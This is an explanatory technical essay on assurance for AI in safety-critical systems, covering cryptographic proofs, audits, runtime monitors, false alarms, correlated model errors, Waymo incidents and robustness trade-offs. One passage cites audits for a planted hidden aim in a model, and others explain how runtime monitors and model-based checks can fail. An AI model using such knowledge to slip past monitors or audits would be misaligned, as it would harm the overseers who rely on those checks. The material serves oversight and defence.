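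An auditor may examine one model while the company serves customers another. Cryptography offers a way to rule this out. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the proof, and a "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

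The difficulty is to make checking much cheaper than repeating the whole calculation. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying tables of numbers called matrices, and a simple trick shows how a random test can help. Suppose the company claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *C* = [19 22; 43 50]

with a semicolon between rows. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, say (1, 1), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*:

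- *Br* is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and *A*(*Br*) is (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93).
- *Cr* is (19 + 22, 43 + 50) = (41, 93), which matches.

If the company had put 51 in place of 50, *Cr* would be (41, 94) and the check would fail. The error goes undetected only when the second number in *r* is 0, which happens half the time. The chance that it goes undetected in 20 independent checks is about one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product directly takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while one check takes about 50 million.

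In this version the checker sees the matrices. Practical systems use more elaborate random tests that hide the weights and cover every step of the network. The company does most of the work, because producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving an entire calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reported a proof for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundredth of that size, in under 25 seconds. GPT-2 does the calculation in a fraction of a second.

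At such speeds, nobody could prove every answer from a popular service, or every frame from a runway camera that takes ten pictures a second. But a company could prove a random sample of outputs, or the few frames before an accident. If the company has to log its outputs before the auditor chooses the sample, even a small sample would make it risky to switch models secretly. If a different model produced 5% of the outputs, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

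The proof establishes only that certain weights turned a certain input into a certain output. It doesn't show that the weights are safe, that they came from the training data the company describes, or that the input is what the camera captured. A network that places every corner on the taxiway would still produce valid proofs. The commitment also has to match the weights the auditor examined, or the proof applies to a model that nobody has checked.

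### Can auditability be measured?

A checklist is the obvious way to compare the auditability of two products. An assessor can check whether the company has hashes of its model's weights, logs of the right events, a way to rerun the model, and a procedure for giving outsiders access. The international logging draft's definition of auditability suits this approach because it refers to the capability to collect evidence and make it available for an audit. Internal audits also count under the draft's definitions, so a system could qualify as auditable without any outsider seeing the evidence.

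Supporters of checklists can point out that checklists are cheap and fairly objective. Two assessors will usually agree on whether a log of camera faults exists, but may disagree for weeks about whether an audit was good. Missing records are also decisive, because nobody can reconstruct an approach that the aircraft didn't record.

Complete records make an audit possible, but they don't guarantee that it would find the fault. Uber's self-driving car recorded enough to reconstruct a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, to within fractions of a second, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Yet investigators learned that Arizona's transport and public safety departments and its committee on self-driving cars had collected no safety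 information from the companies. The cars might have done well on a checklist of logs, but no outside body was using the evidence.

A more demanding measure is the share of known faults that auditors find. Someone plants faults in copies of a system, as Marks and colleagues did, and independent teams try to find them using the records and access that real auditors would have. For the runway network, the faults might include shifted corner labels for one airport, a missing type of runway, and a patch of paint that makes the network mislocate the runway. If the teams always found the shifted labels but never the missing runway type, the company would know which records to improve.

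Such tests are expensive, and small ones provide little evidence. All three teams with full access found the hidden aim, but with only three results, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The results also depend on the auditors' skill, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there were no generally accepted criteria, methods or tools for auditing AI, and asked what the limits of such audits are. The logging standards will supply some of the criteria, but the limits will stay largely unknown until many more auditors have searched for faults that someone else can confirm are there.

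For now, a checklist makes sense as a minimum condition. A certifier should reject a system that fails it, but passing should count for much less than failing. The certifier could also reasonably ask for the results of at least one search for planted faults, including how many faults were planted, what access the auditors had, and which faults they missed.

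## How is resilience built and measured?

An auditor can spend weeks finding out why the runway network misplaced a corner, but the crew has only a few seconds to deal with the error. Engineers therefore have to decide before the flight what will happen when the network goes wrong. Resilience here means that the aircraft keeps the landing guidance it needs or gets it back in time. Most of this resilience comes from equipment around the network.

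### Detect, limit, switch, recover

Suppose the low sun blinds the camera 400 feet above the ground. A resilient landing system would respond in this order:

1. A runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that watches the network in operation, detects that the image is almost white.
2. The system limits the effect by discarding the network's corners, so that they can't corrupt the smoothed estimate of the aircraft's position.
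3. It switches to a fallback, such as a radio-based landing aid, or tells the pilot to abandon the landing.
4. It returns to the camera after the images have been normal for several seconds.

The ISO/IEC draft on resilience lists 44 techniques that engineers can use for this. It doesn't arrange them by step, and many help with more than one step. The table gives a few of the most relevant.

| Step | Techniques in the draft | Possible use in the landing system |
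|---|---|---|
| Detect | Anomaly detection, resilience monitoring | Check the brightness of each image and whether the corners jump |
| Limit | Segmentation, loose coupling | Keep a camera fault from affecting the altimeter display |
| Switch | Redundancy, substitution, safe state | Use the radio-based aid, or climb away |
| Recover | Protective recovery, replacement | Restart the camera, but check its output before showing it to the pilot |

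Protective recovery means ensuring that recovery itself causes no unacceptable loss. If the system went back to the camera after one good image, the guidance might switch back and forth between two sources as the sun moved in and out of view, which could be worse for the pilot than having no camera.

The draft also points out that engineers can't always predict what will go wrong, so they should work out how to restore a lost capability whatever the cause. For example, a plan for when a camera gives no usable image covers sun glare, ice and a dead insect on the lens.

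### A simple controller behind a learned one

The NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) uses "runtime assurance" to mean a monitor combined with the action it triggers. It describes a learned component surrounded by simpler parts that engineers can verify: an input check, a monitor, a switch and a backup. When the monitor detects a bad input, a deviant output or a faulty computation, the switch replaces the learned component with the backup. The backup may offer a reduced service as long as it is safe.

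The best-known design of this type is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complicated controller runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not bring it to safety.

The hard part is working out when to switch. Take an aircraft that is rolling along the runway after touchdown and drifting sideways at speed *v*. If switching takes *t* seconds and the backup can then reduce the drift by *a* metres per second every second, the aircraft needs this much room to its side:

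*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

With a half-second switch and *a* = 1, a drift of 2 metres per second needs 1 + 2 = 3 metres, and a drift of 4 metres per second needs 2 + 8 = 10 metres. A monitor that always switched 5 metres from the edge would therefore switch too late for the faster drift and would often interrupt a slow one unnecessarily.

Versions of this idea are already in service. Brat and Pai's examples include a system on military aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system takes control and steers the aircraft onto a safe path.

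Runtime assurance is attractive for learned components because it replaces one impossible test with two feasible ones. Suppose the runway network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail to deal with it one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, wrong guidance gets through on one approach in a million. Supporting that figure directly would take 3 million clean approaches, but 3,000 clean trials of each part are enough to support the two separate rates. (The 3,000 trials of the monitor have to be cases in which the network is wrong, so the testers must find or create them.)

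That calculation does not hold if the monitor tends to fail when the network does. Brat and Pai therefore recommend ensuring that conditions that disable the main component do not also disable the monitor. They also recommend that engineers verify the fallback from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. For example, abandoning a landing is routine at 400 feet but may not be when the aircraft is slow and about to touch down.

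In their view, developers who use runtime assurance still need to assure the learned component. This seems right, because a network that failed on one in ten approaches would need the fallback so often that even a very good one would eventually miss a failure.

The monitor for the runway network can be much cruder than the network itself. If it could locate the runway exactly, the network would be unnecessary. A satellite position accurate to ten metres isn't good enough to guide a landing, but it can show that the network has chosen a taxiway 150 metres from the runway. It wouldn't catch an error of five metres, so the engineers still have to show by other means that such errors are rare or harmless.

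Aviation has a standard practice for runtime assurance, ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), and NASA has tested the approach in flight. In the tests that Ancel (2024) describes, small drones carried software that assessed risk during the flight and ran independently of the unassured autopilot. The software could start an emergency manoeuvre by itself or through the pilot.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report from the US Federal Aviation Administration, assesses runtime assurance and contingency management, which means planning how to respond to trouble in flight. It presents both as ways to reduce risk but does not claim the problem is solved. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research into real-time monitoring and how people and AI work together. The project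 behind it ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report may not cover the newest techniques.

### Most alarms can be false

Each network in the centre-line system of Paul and colleagues has an input filter that blocks images too different from the training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. A blocked image produces no output. In that design, misleading output is potentially catastrophic, and so is losing the output of all three networks. Filters that block too many images can therefore cause the second failure while preventing the first.

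False alarms are a problem even for a filter that sounds accurate. Suppose one image in 1,000 is out-of-distribution, and the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. This is what happens to 100,000 images:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 out-of-distribution images | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 ordinary images | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (about 9%) are real. At ten images per second, a three-minute approach would have about 18 false alarms. A pilot who saw them all would soon learn to ignore them, and a system that aborted the approach at every alarm would be unable to land.

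The share of the filter's alarms that are real depends on how common out-of-distribution images are. If half of the images on a smoky day are out-of-distribution, about 99% of the alarms are real. A company that advertises the reliability of its alarms should therefore state how common such images were in its test.

Benchmarks usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random strange image as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) tested detectors on a network trained on ImageNet photographs. One of the better methods, ASH, scored about 96% when the strange images were very different from the training images, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 78% when they showed new categories that resembled the old ones. Newer methods have improved on these scores, but the gap between easy and hard cases matters for a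 runway camera because a taxiway looks a lot like a runway.

These scores can be compared with the example if we assume that the detector's ratings of ordinary and strange images follow two bell curves of the same width. Under that assumption, a detector that catches 95% of strange images wrongly flags about 20% of ordinary ones if its AUROC is 96%, and about 71% if it is 78%. Flagging only 1%, as the filter in the example does, would take an AUROC of about 99.7%. That filter is therefore much better than the benchmarked method, even though it produced ten false alarms for every real one.

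Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after the filter flags several images in a row. If errors on successive images were independent, the chance of the filter wrongly flagging three normal images in a row at a given moment would be one in a million, and it would still flag three strange images in a row 86% of the time. The delay would be a fraction of a second. But successive images share the same light and dirt on the lens, so errors tend to come in runs, and testers have to measure false alarms over whole approaches.

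A new advertising hoarding beside a runway may trigger the filter for strange images even when the network locates the runway's corners perfectly. Such a filter would also miss ordinary-looking images that the network gets wrong. Paul and colleagues list as open questions how to define an abnormal image and how to detect a network's failures while it is running.

### Why backups fail together

Paul and colleagues' system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. The cameras protect the system well against the failure of one, but much less well against low sun, which can blind all three.

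Software has the same weakness even when different people write it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran each of 27 versions of a program for a simple antimissile system on a million test inputs. Students at two universities, working separately, had written the versions from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and two inputs caused eight versions to fail.

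The student programmers had not copied each other, but they made mistakes on the same hard inputs. Networks trained on similar images have even more in common than the students did, because if the shared data lacks a kind of runway, none of them was trained on it.

Language models also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

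Correlated errors weaken any alarm that relies on disagreement between models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If instead both are wrong on 5% of questions and agree in 60% of those cases, 3% of the answers are wrong without triggering the alarm, nine times as many. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a check by another model may miss a larger share of them.

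The usual remedy is diversification, another technique in the ISO/IEC draft, which means using different technologies, data sources or suppliers so that the same cause is less likely to make them all fail. A radio-based landing aid doesn't depend on light, so it complements the runway camera better than a second camera with a second network would. It can still have its own faults, and a power failure on the aircraft could disable both.

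Whatever the backup is, an assessor shouldn't accept a joint failure rate calculated by multiplying the separate rates. Testers should run all the channels through the same approaches and count how often they fail together. For very rare failures this count will be zero, and the assessor must again rely on the 3/*n* bound.

### The metric can pick the winner

Two landing systems fail at the start of a 60-second test, one partially and the other completely. Performance is the share of camera images that produce usable corners. The first system's performance drops to 40%, stays there for 10 seconds and then climbs steadily back to 100% over 20 seconds. The second system's performance drops to 0% for 12 seconds, then immediately returns to 100% and stays there.

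Average performance is the area under the performance curve divided by the length of the test. In the partial failure, the system loses the equivalent of 0.6 × 10 = 6 seconds of full service while performance is at its lowest, and another ½ × 0.6 × 20 = 6 seconds during recovery. In the total outage, the system also loses 12 seconds, so both systems score 48/60 = 0.80.

The TAID Working Group suggests measuring resilience by the mean time to recovery instead, and gives a formula for availability:

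availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. In a single test this amounts to the share of time for which the system is working, so someone has to decide how much performance counts as working.

| Measure | Partial failure | Total outage | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| Time to full recovery | 30 seconds | 12 seconds | Total outage |
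| Lowest performance | 40% | 0% | Partial failure |
| Availability if 40% is enough | 100% | 80% | Partial failure |
| Availability if 70% is needed | 67% | 80% | Total outage |
| Availability if 100% is needed | 50% | 80% | Total outage |

For a landing, the partial failure is probably preferable. The landing system smooths its estimates, so four usable images per second may be enough to keep the guidance steady, whereas an aircraft at 70 knots travels more than 400 metres during a 12-second outage. The shorter interruption could be preferable for a different task. If the guidance fed an autopilot that needed every image, for example, neither system would be usable until it had fully recovered.

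Averages can also mislead over a longer period. Suppose a system has ten outages in a year, nine lasting 2 seconds and one lasting 5 minutes. Its mean time to recovery is about 32 seconds, which is far from the length of any of them. If engineers eliminate the nine short outages, the mean rises to 5 minutes, so the system seems to have become much less resilient although it fails less often and no outage has become longer. Availability would improve, but it doesn't show how long each outage lasts. An availability of 99% could mean one second of outage in every 100 or one hour in every 100, and these need very different fallbacks.

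The length of the test also affects the result. Both landing systems would average 0.98 if performance were measured over 10 minutes instead of 60 seconds. And if nobody notices that the network has locked on to a taxiway, the timing of recovery may never begin.

The ISO/IEC draft offers a better starting point in its project planning advice, which is to define an acceptable recovery time and a minimum acceptable capability. For the landing system, these might be 5 seconds and three usable images per second. Testers could then cause faults by covering the lens or feeding in old images, and report the share of faults for which the system met both limits. The result would still depend on which faults they chose, but the limits would be based on what the aircraft needs.

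### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can recognise a dark traffic light and treat the junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a person at a remote centre and waits for the reply before crossing. This is a common kind of fallback, and it is normally quick.

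Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to a California regulator. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

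A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests per minute and usually receive 6, so hardly anyone waits. If a blackout raises this to 14, the queue grows by 4 every minute. After 55 minutes, 220 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 22 minutes to reach the front. Meanwhile, the stationary cars hold up traffic, which can lead to more requests. Each car's monitor detects uncertainty as it should, but all the cars share one fallback, and the blackout makes many of them need it at once.

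Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It also counted 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a city hearing, but it seems to have mistaken stops for cars.

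The 96% recovery figure gives the same weight to a two-minute wait on an empty street as to the obstruction of an ambulance. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Outsiders cannot calculate the mean time to recovery, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

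Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode a failure of operational management rather than software, according to Fortune (2025). The timeline partly supports him, since the cars coped for hours and the company took almost another hour to suspend the service after requests surged. However, the system was designed to make a car wait for an answer, however long that took. A car that pulled over after a minute without a reply would have caused less trouble.

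Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and can mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo director said at the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for confirmation before crossing. This should prevent the same queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where a car is unsure, so the company needs evidence that the cars cross safely without it. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence, though a person had confirmed an unknown number of them.

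### The closed freeway lanes

An earthquake or a mobile network failure could still overload Waymo's remote staff, but the cars would at least detect that they needed help. In the incidents with the construction closure and the highway patrol, which led to California's freeway order of 11 November 2026, the cars apparently failed at detection. All the other steps depend on detection, so a fallback can't help a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

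Even with better detection, a car has fewer safe fallbacks on a freeway. It can stop on a quiet street when its confidence is low, but stopping in a freeway lane may be more dangerous than driving on. The car needs a plan for reaching the shoulder or the next exit, and the closure may have blocked both.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its order barring Waymo from the state's freeways applies to the company's permits for both public service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered freeway service, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of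 its self-driving cars*, 2026). It kept its service on city streets.

This is graceful degradation at the fleet level, because Waymo suspended the part of the service it couldn't trust and kept the rest. Pausing in other states was also sensible, since cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in Phoenix as in San Francisco. But a regulator had to trigger the fallback, and it was the second freeway pause of the year.

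*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that recalls followed within days. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) adds that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, but six months later the fleet had still not recovered from this fault. A measure based on outages would have missed the problem, because no car had broken down.

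The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). To support a claim that it has corrected them, the company could stage closures with different cones, signs, lighting and police vehicles. If its cars stayed out of 300 independently chosen closures, the 3/*n* bound would put the incursion rate below about 1%. A fleet that passes many closures every day would need a much lower rate, and the result would hold only for closures like the staged ones.

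## Where do the properties support each other, and where do they conflict?

Some of these properties support each other, but engineers often have to give up some of one to get more of another. For example, Waymo removed a human check at junctions where the traffic lights are out to make its fleet more resilient to blackouts.

Two properties can be related in three ways:

- One may need the other. A proof about the runway network is of little use unless records show that the aircraft carries that exact network, so verifiability needs auditability.
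- One may make the other harder to achieve. If the network keeps learning in flight, yesterday's proof no longer applies to it.
- Both may compete for the same budget, such as money, test flights or computing power. If an explanation takes 300 runs of the network and the onboard computer manages ten runs per second, each explanation takes half a minute. Engineers might prefer to use that computing power for a second network.

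A faster computer would end the competition for computing power, but it wouldn't make an old proof apply to a new network.

| Pair | Main relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability and explainability | Explainability needs auditability | Nobody can explain a misplaced corner after a crash if the aircraft didn't record the image |
| Auditability and verifiability | Verifiability needs auditability | Records tie a proof or test result to the network on board |
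| Auditability and resilience | Resilience can hinder auditability | Restarting a failed camera may erase the evidence of why it failed |
| Auditability and robustness | Auditability helps, but also exposes weaknesses | The weights help an auditor find images that fool the network, and would help an attacker too |
| Explainability and verifiability | Mostly supportive | Engineers can check a short list of rules one by one |
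| Explainability and resilience | Resilience can hinder explainability | If either of two clues is enough to find the runway, removing one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant |
| Explainability and robustness | Often supportive | Maps of what influences a robust network tend to look more meaningful to people |
| Verifiability and resilience | Each can help or hinder | Adaptation outdates a proof, but a fallback is more useful if engineers have verified it |
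| Verifiability and robustness | Independent, but often supportive | A network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it |
| Resilience and robustness | Supportive, but they compete for money | A robust network needs its fallback less often, but the same money could buy a second sensor |

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses two examples to show that robustness and the ability to certify it are logically independent. Training on heavily altered images can make a network hard to fool without providing any way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the distance from any input to the nearest point where the answer changes, but that distance may be tiny, which would make the classifier easy to fool.

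Most research on trade-offs concerns accuracy, which isn't in the table. Robustness, verifiability and explainability can each seem to reduce it, for different reasons.

### Robustness and accuracy

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. This involves searching for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and training the network to handle the altered image correctly. It often makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and prove it for a simple kind of data.

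Suppose a network has to tell runways from taxiways using 10,001 numerical clues. One strong clue is +1 to indicate a runway or −1 to indicate a taxiway, and it is right 95% of the time. The other 10,000 are weak. Each averages +0.03 for runways and −0.03 for taxiways, but has a standard deviation of 1 across images, so it is right only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

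An attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.06 can't turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but can shift the average of a runway's faint clues from +0.03 to −0.03. Under this attack, a network that relies on the faint clues is right only 0.1% of the time, while one that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, the same as without an attack.

A better network can't avoid the problem by combining the clues. If an attacker shifts the faint clues in a runway image whose strong clue is right, the strong clue still indicates a runway but the faint ones indicate a taxiway. An ordinary taxiway image gives exactly the same pattern when its strong clue is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. The network can't distinguish the two images, so it must misclassify at least one of them.

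If the network makes mistakes on only 1% of ordinary images, it can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked images whose strong clue is correct. These make up 95% of all attacked images, so the network can get at most 19% of the total right this way, and making its mistakes on other ordinary images would gain less. A network with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can't exceed 76%. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, because they come from the clues themselves.

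*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has merit because, among ordinary images with a strong clue for "runway" and an average faint clue of −0.03, taxiways outnumber runways by more than three million to one. The attacker has replaced the evidence more than disguised it, so "taxiway" is the sensible answer for anyone who doesn't know about the attack.

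Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that common image datasets don't have this problem, because their classes are far apart. They compared every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with every image from the other classes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even the closest pair differs by 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while a typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031.

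With such a gap, a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate by assigning each input to the class of the image closest to it. After an attack, a photograph of a frog is at most 0.031 from the original and at least 0.21 − 0.031 = 0.179 from any image in another class, so it is still classified as a frog.

However, this classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class. If it has only the training images for comparison, the closest match to a new picture of a frog may be a picture of an aeroplane. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not all possible images. They attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to training methods, partly because robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for some methods.

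Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different data. The clues in the example overlap between the two classes, whereas CIFAR-10's images don't. Consistent with this, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training on bell-shaped clusters of data, which always overlap, lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in special cases.

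In practice, robust models still lose substantial accuracy, even on well-separated images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was right on 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model was right on 99.5% of ordinary images. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, robust models had average losses of 4 to 14 percentage points on four benchmarks. One robust ImageNet model scored 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

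Adversarial training can have benefits besides robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found that it can raise ordinary accuracy when there are few training images, because the altered images serve as extra data. They also found that maps of which pixels affect a robust network's output match what people see in the image better than an ordinary network's maps do, although a map that looks sensible can still misrepresent how the network produced its output. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports a similar pattern in much simpler models, where higher robustness came with shorter explanations and somewhat lower accuracy.

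### Verifiability and accuracy

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks, but verifiers usually can't prove that they do. Certified training makes proofs easier by including a simple proof method in the training itself. For each training image, the algorithm computes interval bounds on the network's outputs and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. Many methods mix this with adversarial training:

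penalty = (1 − α) × attack penalty + α × bound penalty

A larger α makes the network easier to verify, usually at the expense of ordinary accuracy.

The accuracy suffers partly because interval bounds are loose. In the earlier two-neuron example, they put the lowest possible output at −0.2 when it was 0.4. Certified training would penalise that network for a failure that can't happen. It therefore favours weights for which the loose bounds are nearly correct, even if other weights would classify more images correctly. Tighter bounds, however, have generally given worse results, apparently because they make the penalty harder to minimise.

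Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They used ordinary adversarial training for the first, then trained the second to imitate it while also satisfying interval bounds. The table gives results for changes of up to two brightness steps out of 255.

| | Adversarially trained | Trained for proof |
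|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary images | 88.7% | 79.2% |
| Correct and withstood a strong attack | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Correct and proved robust | about 0% | 65.1% |

Training for provable robustness lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points but measured robustness by only 4. The verifier could then prove almost all of the robustness indicated by the attack test. For the adversarially trained network, the verifier failed on each of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds per image. With changes of up to eight steps, ordinary accuracy fell much more, from 73.6% to 53.7%.

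No single combination of ordinary and proved accuracy is best for everyone. An earlier method, CC-DIST, reached 81.6% ordinary accuracy with 64.6% proved, and an engineer might reasonably prefer it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) therefore compares methods across a range of trade-offs. It found that some of the apparent trade-off came from poor tuning. For example, better settings raised the ordinary accuracy of one older method by nearly 6 points. For changes of eight steps, however, newer methods barely improved on older ones. Researchers also commonly choose their settings using the test images, which makes published results look better than they would be on new images.

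Another approach is to design the network so that its output can't change too quickly. If *L* is the most that the outputs can change per unit of change in the input, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two highest class scores, Brau and colleagues give a distance within which the answer can't change:

*r* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (√2 × *L*)

Here both distances are the square root of the sum of squared changes. Computing *r* takes one ordinary run of the network and no separate verifier. With *L* = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, *r* is about 0.49, nearly half the range of a single pixel value scaled from 0 to 1. But if all 786,432 values in a runway image change by the same amount, each can change by only about a seventh of a brightness step, so the guarantee would be too weak to cover a change in daylight.

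*LipNeXt* (2026) scales this type of network to more than a billion parameters and trains it on ImageNet, so size alone no longer rules out the approach. Like other proofs of local robustness, a certificate for such a network shows that an answer is stable but does not show that it is correct.

### Explainability and accuracy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a model can be accurate without being opaque, at least for structured data in which each feature has a clear meaning, such as a table of bank customers' ages and debts. Many people assume otherwise, which Rudin calls a myth.

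US courts have used a commercial tool called COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The shorter model also leaves less room for clerical errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

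Rudin's other example suggests that readability can even improve accuracy. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by reading its models to find problems in the data, which it then corrected. A comparison on a fixed dataset would miss this advantage because the data stays uncorrected.

Newer and larger comparisons mostly support Rudin. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested a method that makes each prediction by adding up visible contributions from the features. In 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than a leading opaque model. It beat CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, in 266 of those evaluations.

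Unlike Rudin's three rules, however, those predictions are only partly readable. For each new case, the method uses the opaque model to find similar past cases and to provide the targets for fitting a separate formula. A bank customer could see that debt lowered her score by 12 points, but not why the method compared her with those particular customers or why debt counted for so much.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. No method was consistently best at classification, so finding one readable model inaccurate doesn't show that all of them are. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train, which shows that readability can require extra computing time. The study doesn't measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models.

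The case for readable models is much weaker for images and language. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she argues that engineers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy. A single pixel means nothing to a reader, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model that adds up a score for each word might count both "not" and "bad" against a film, and so classify "not bad" as strong criticism.

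For these tasks, engineers can at least limit how much of the system is opaque. In the landing system, conventional software performs every step after corner detection, so an investigator can check those steps. A single network that turned images directly into steering commands might be more accurate, but it would also hide the geometric calculations.

### Auditability against privacy and security

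Auditability can conflict with privacy, because auditors want complete records and the people in those records may want as little kept as possible. In the Tempe crash, the main evidence that the operator had been looking away came from a camera pointed at her. Not filming her would have protected her privacy but left investigators with a much weaker case.

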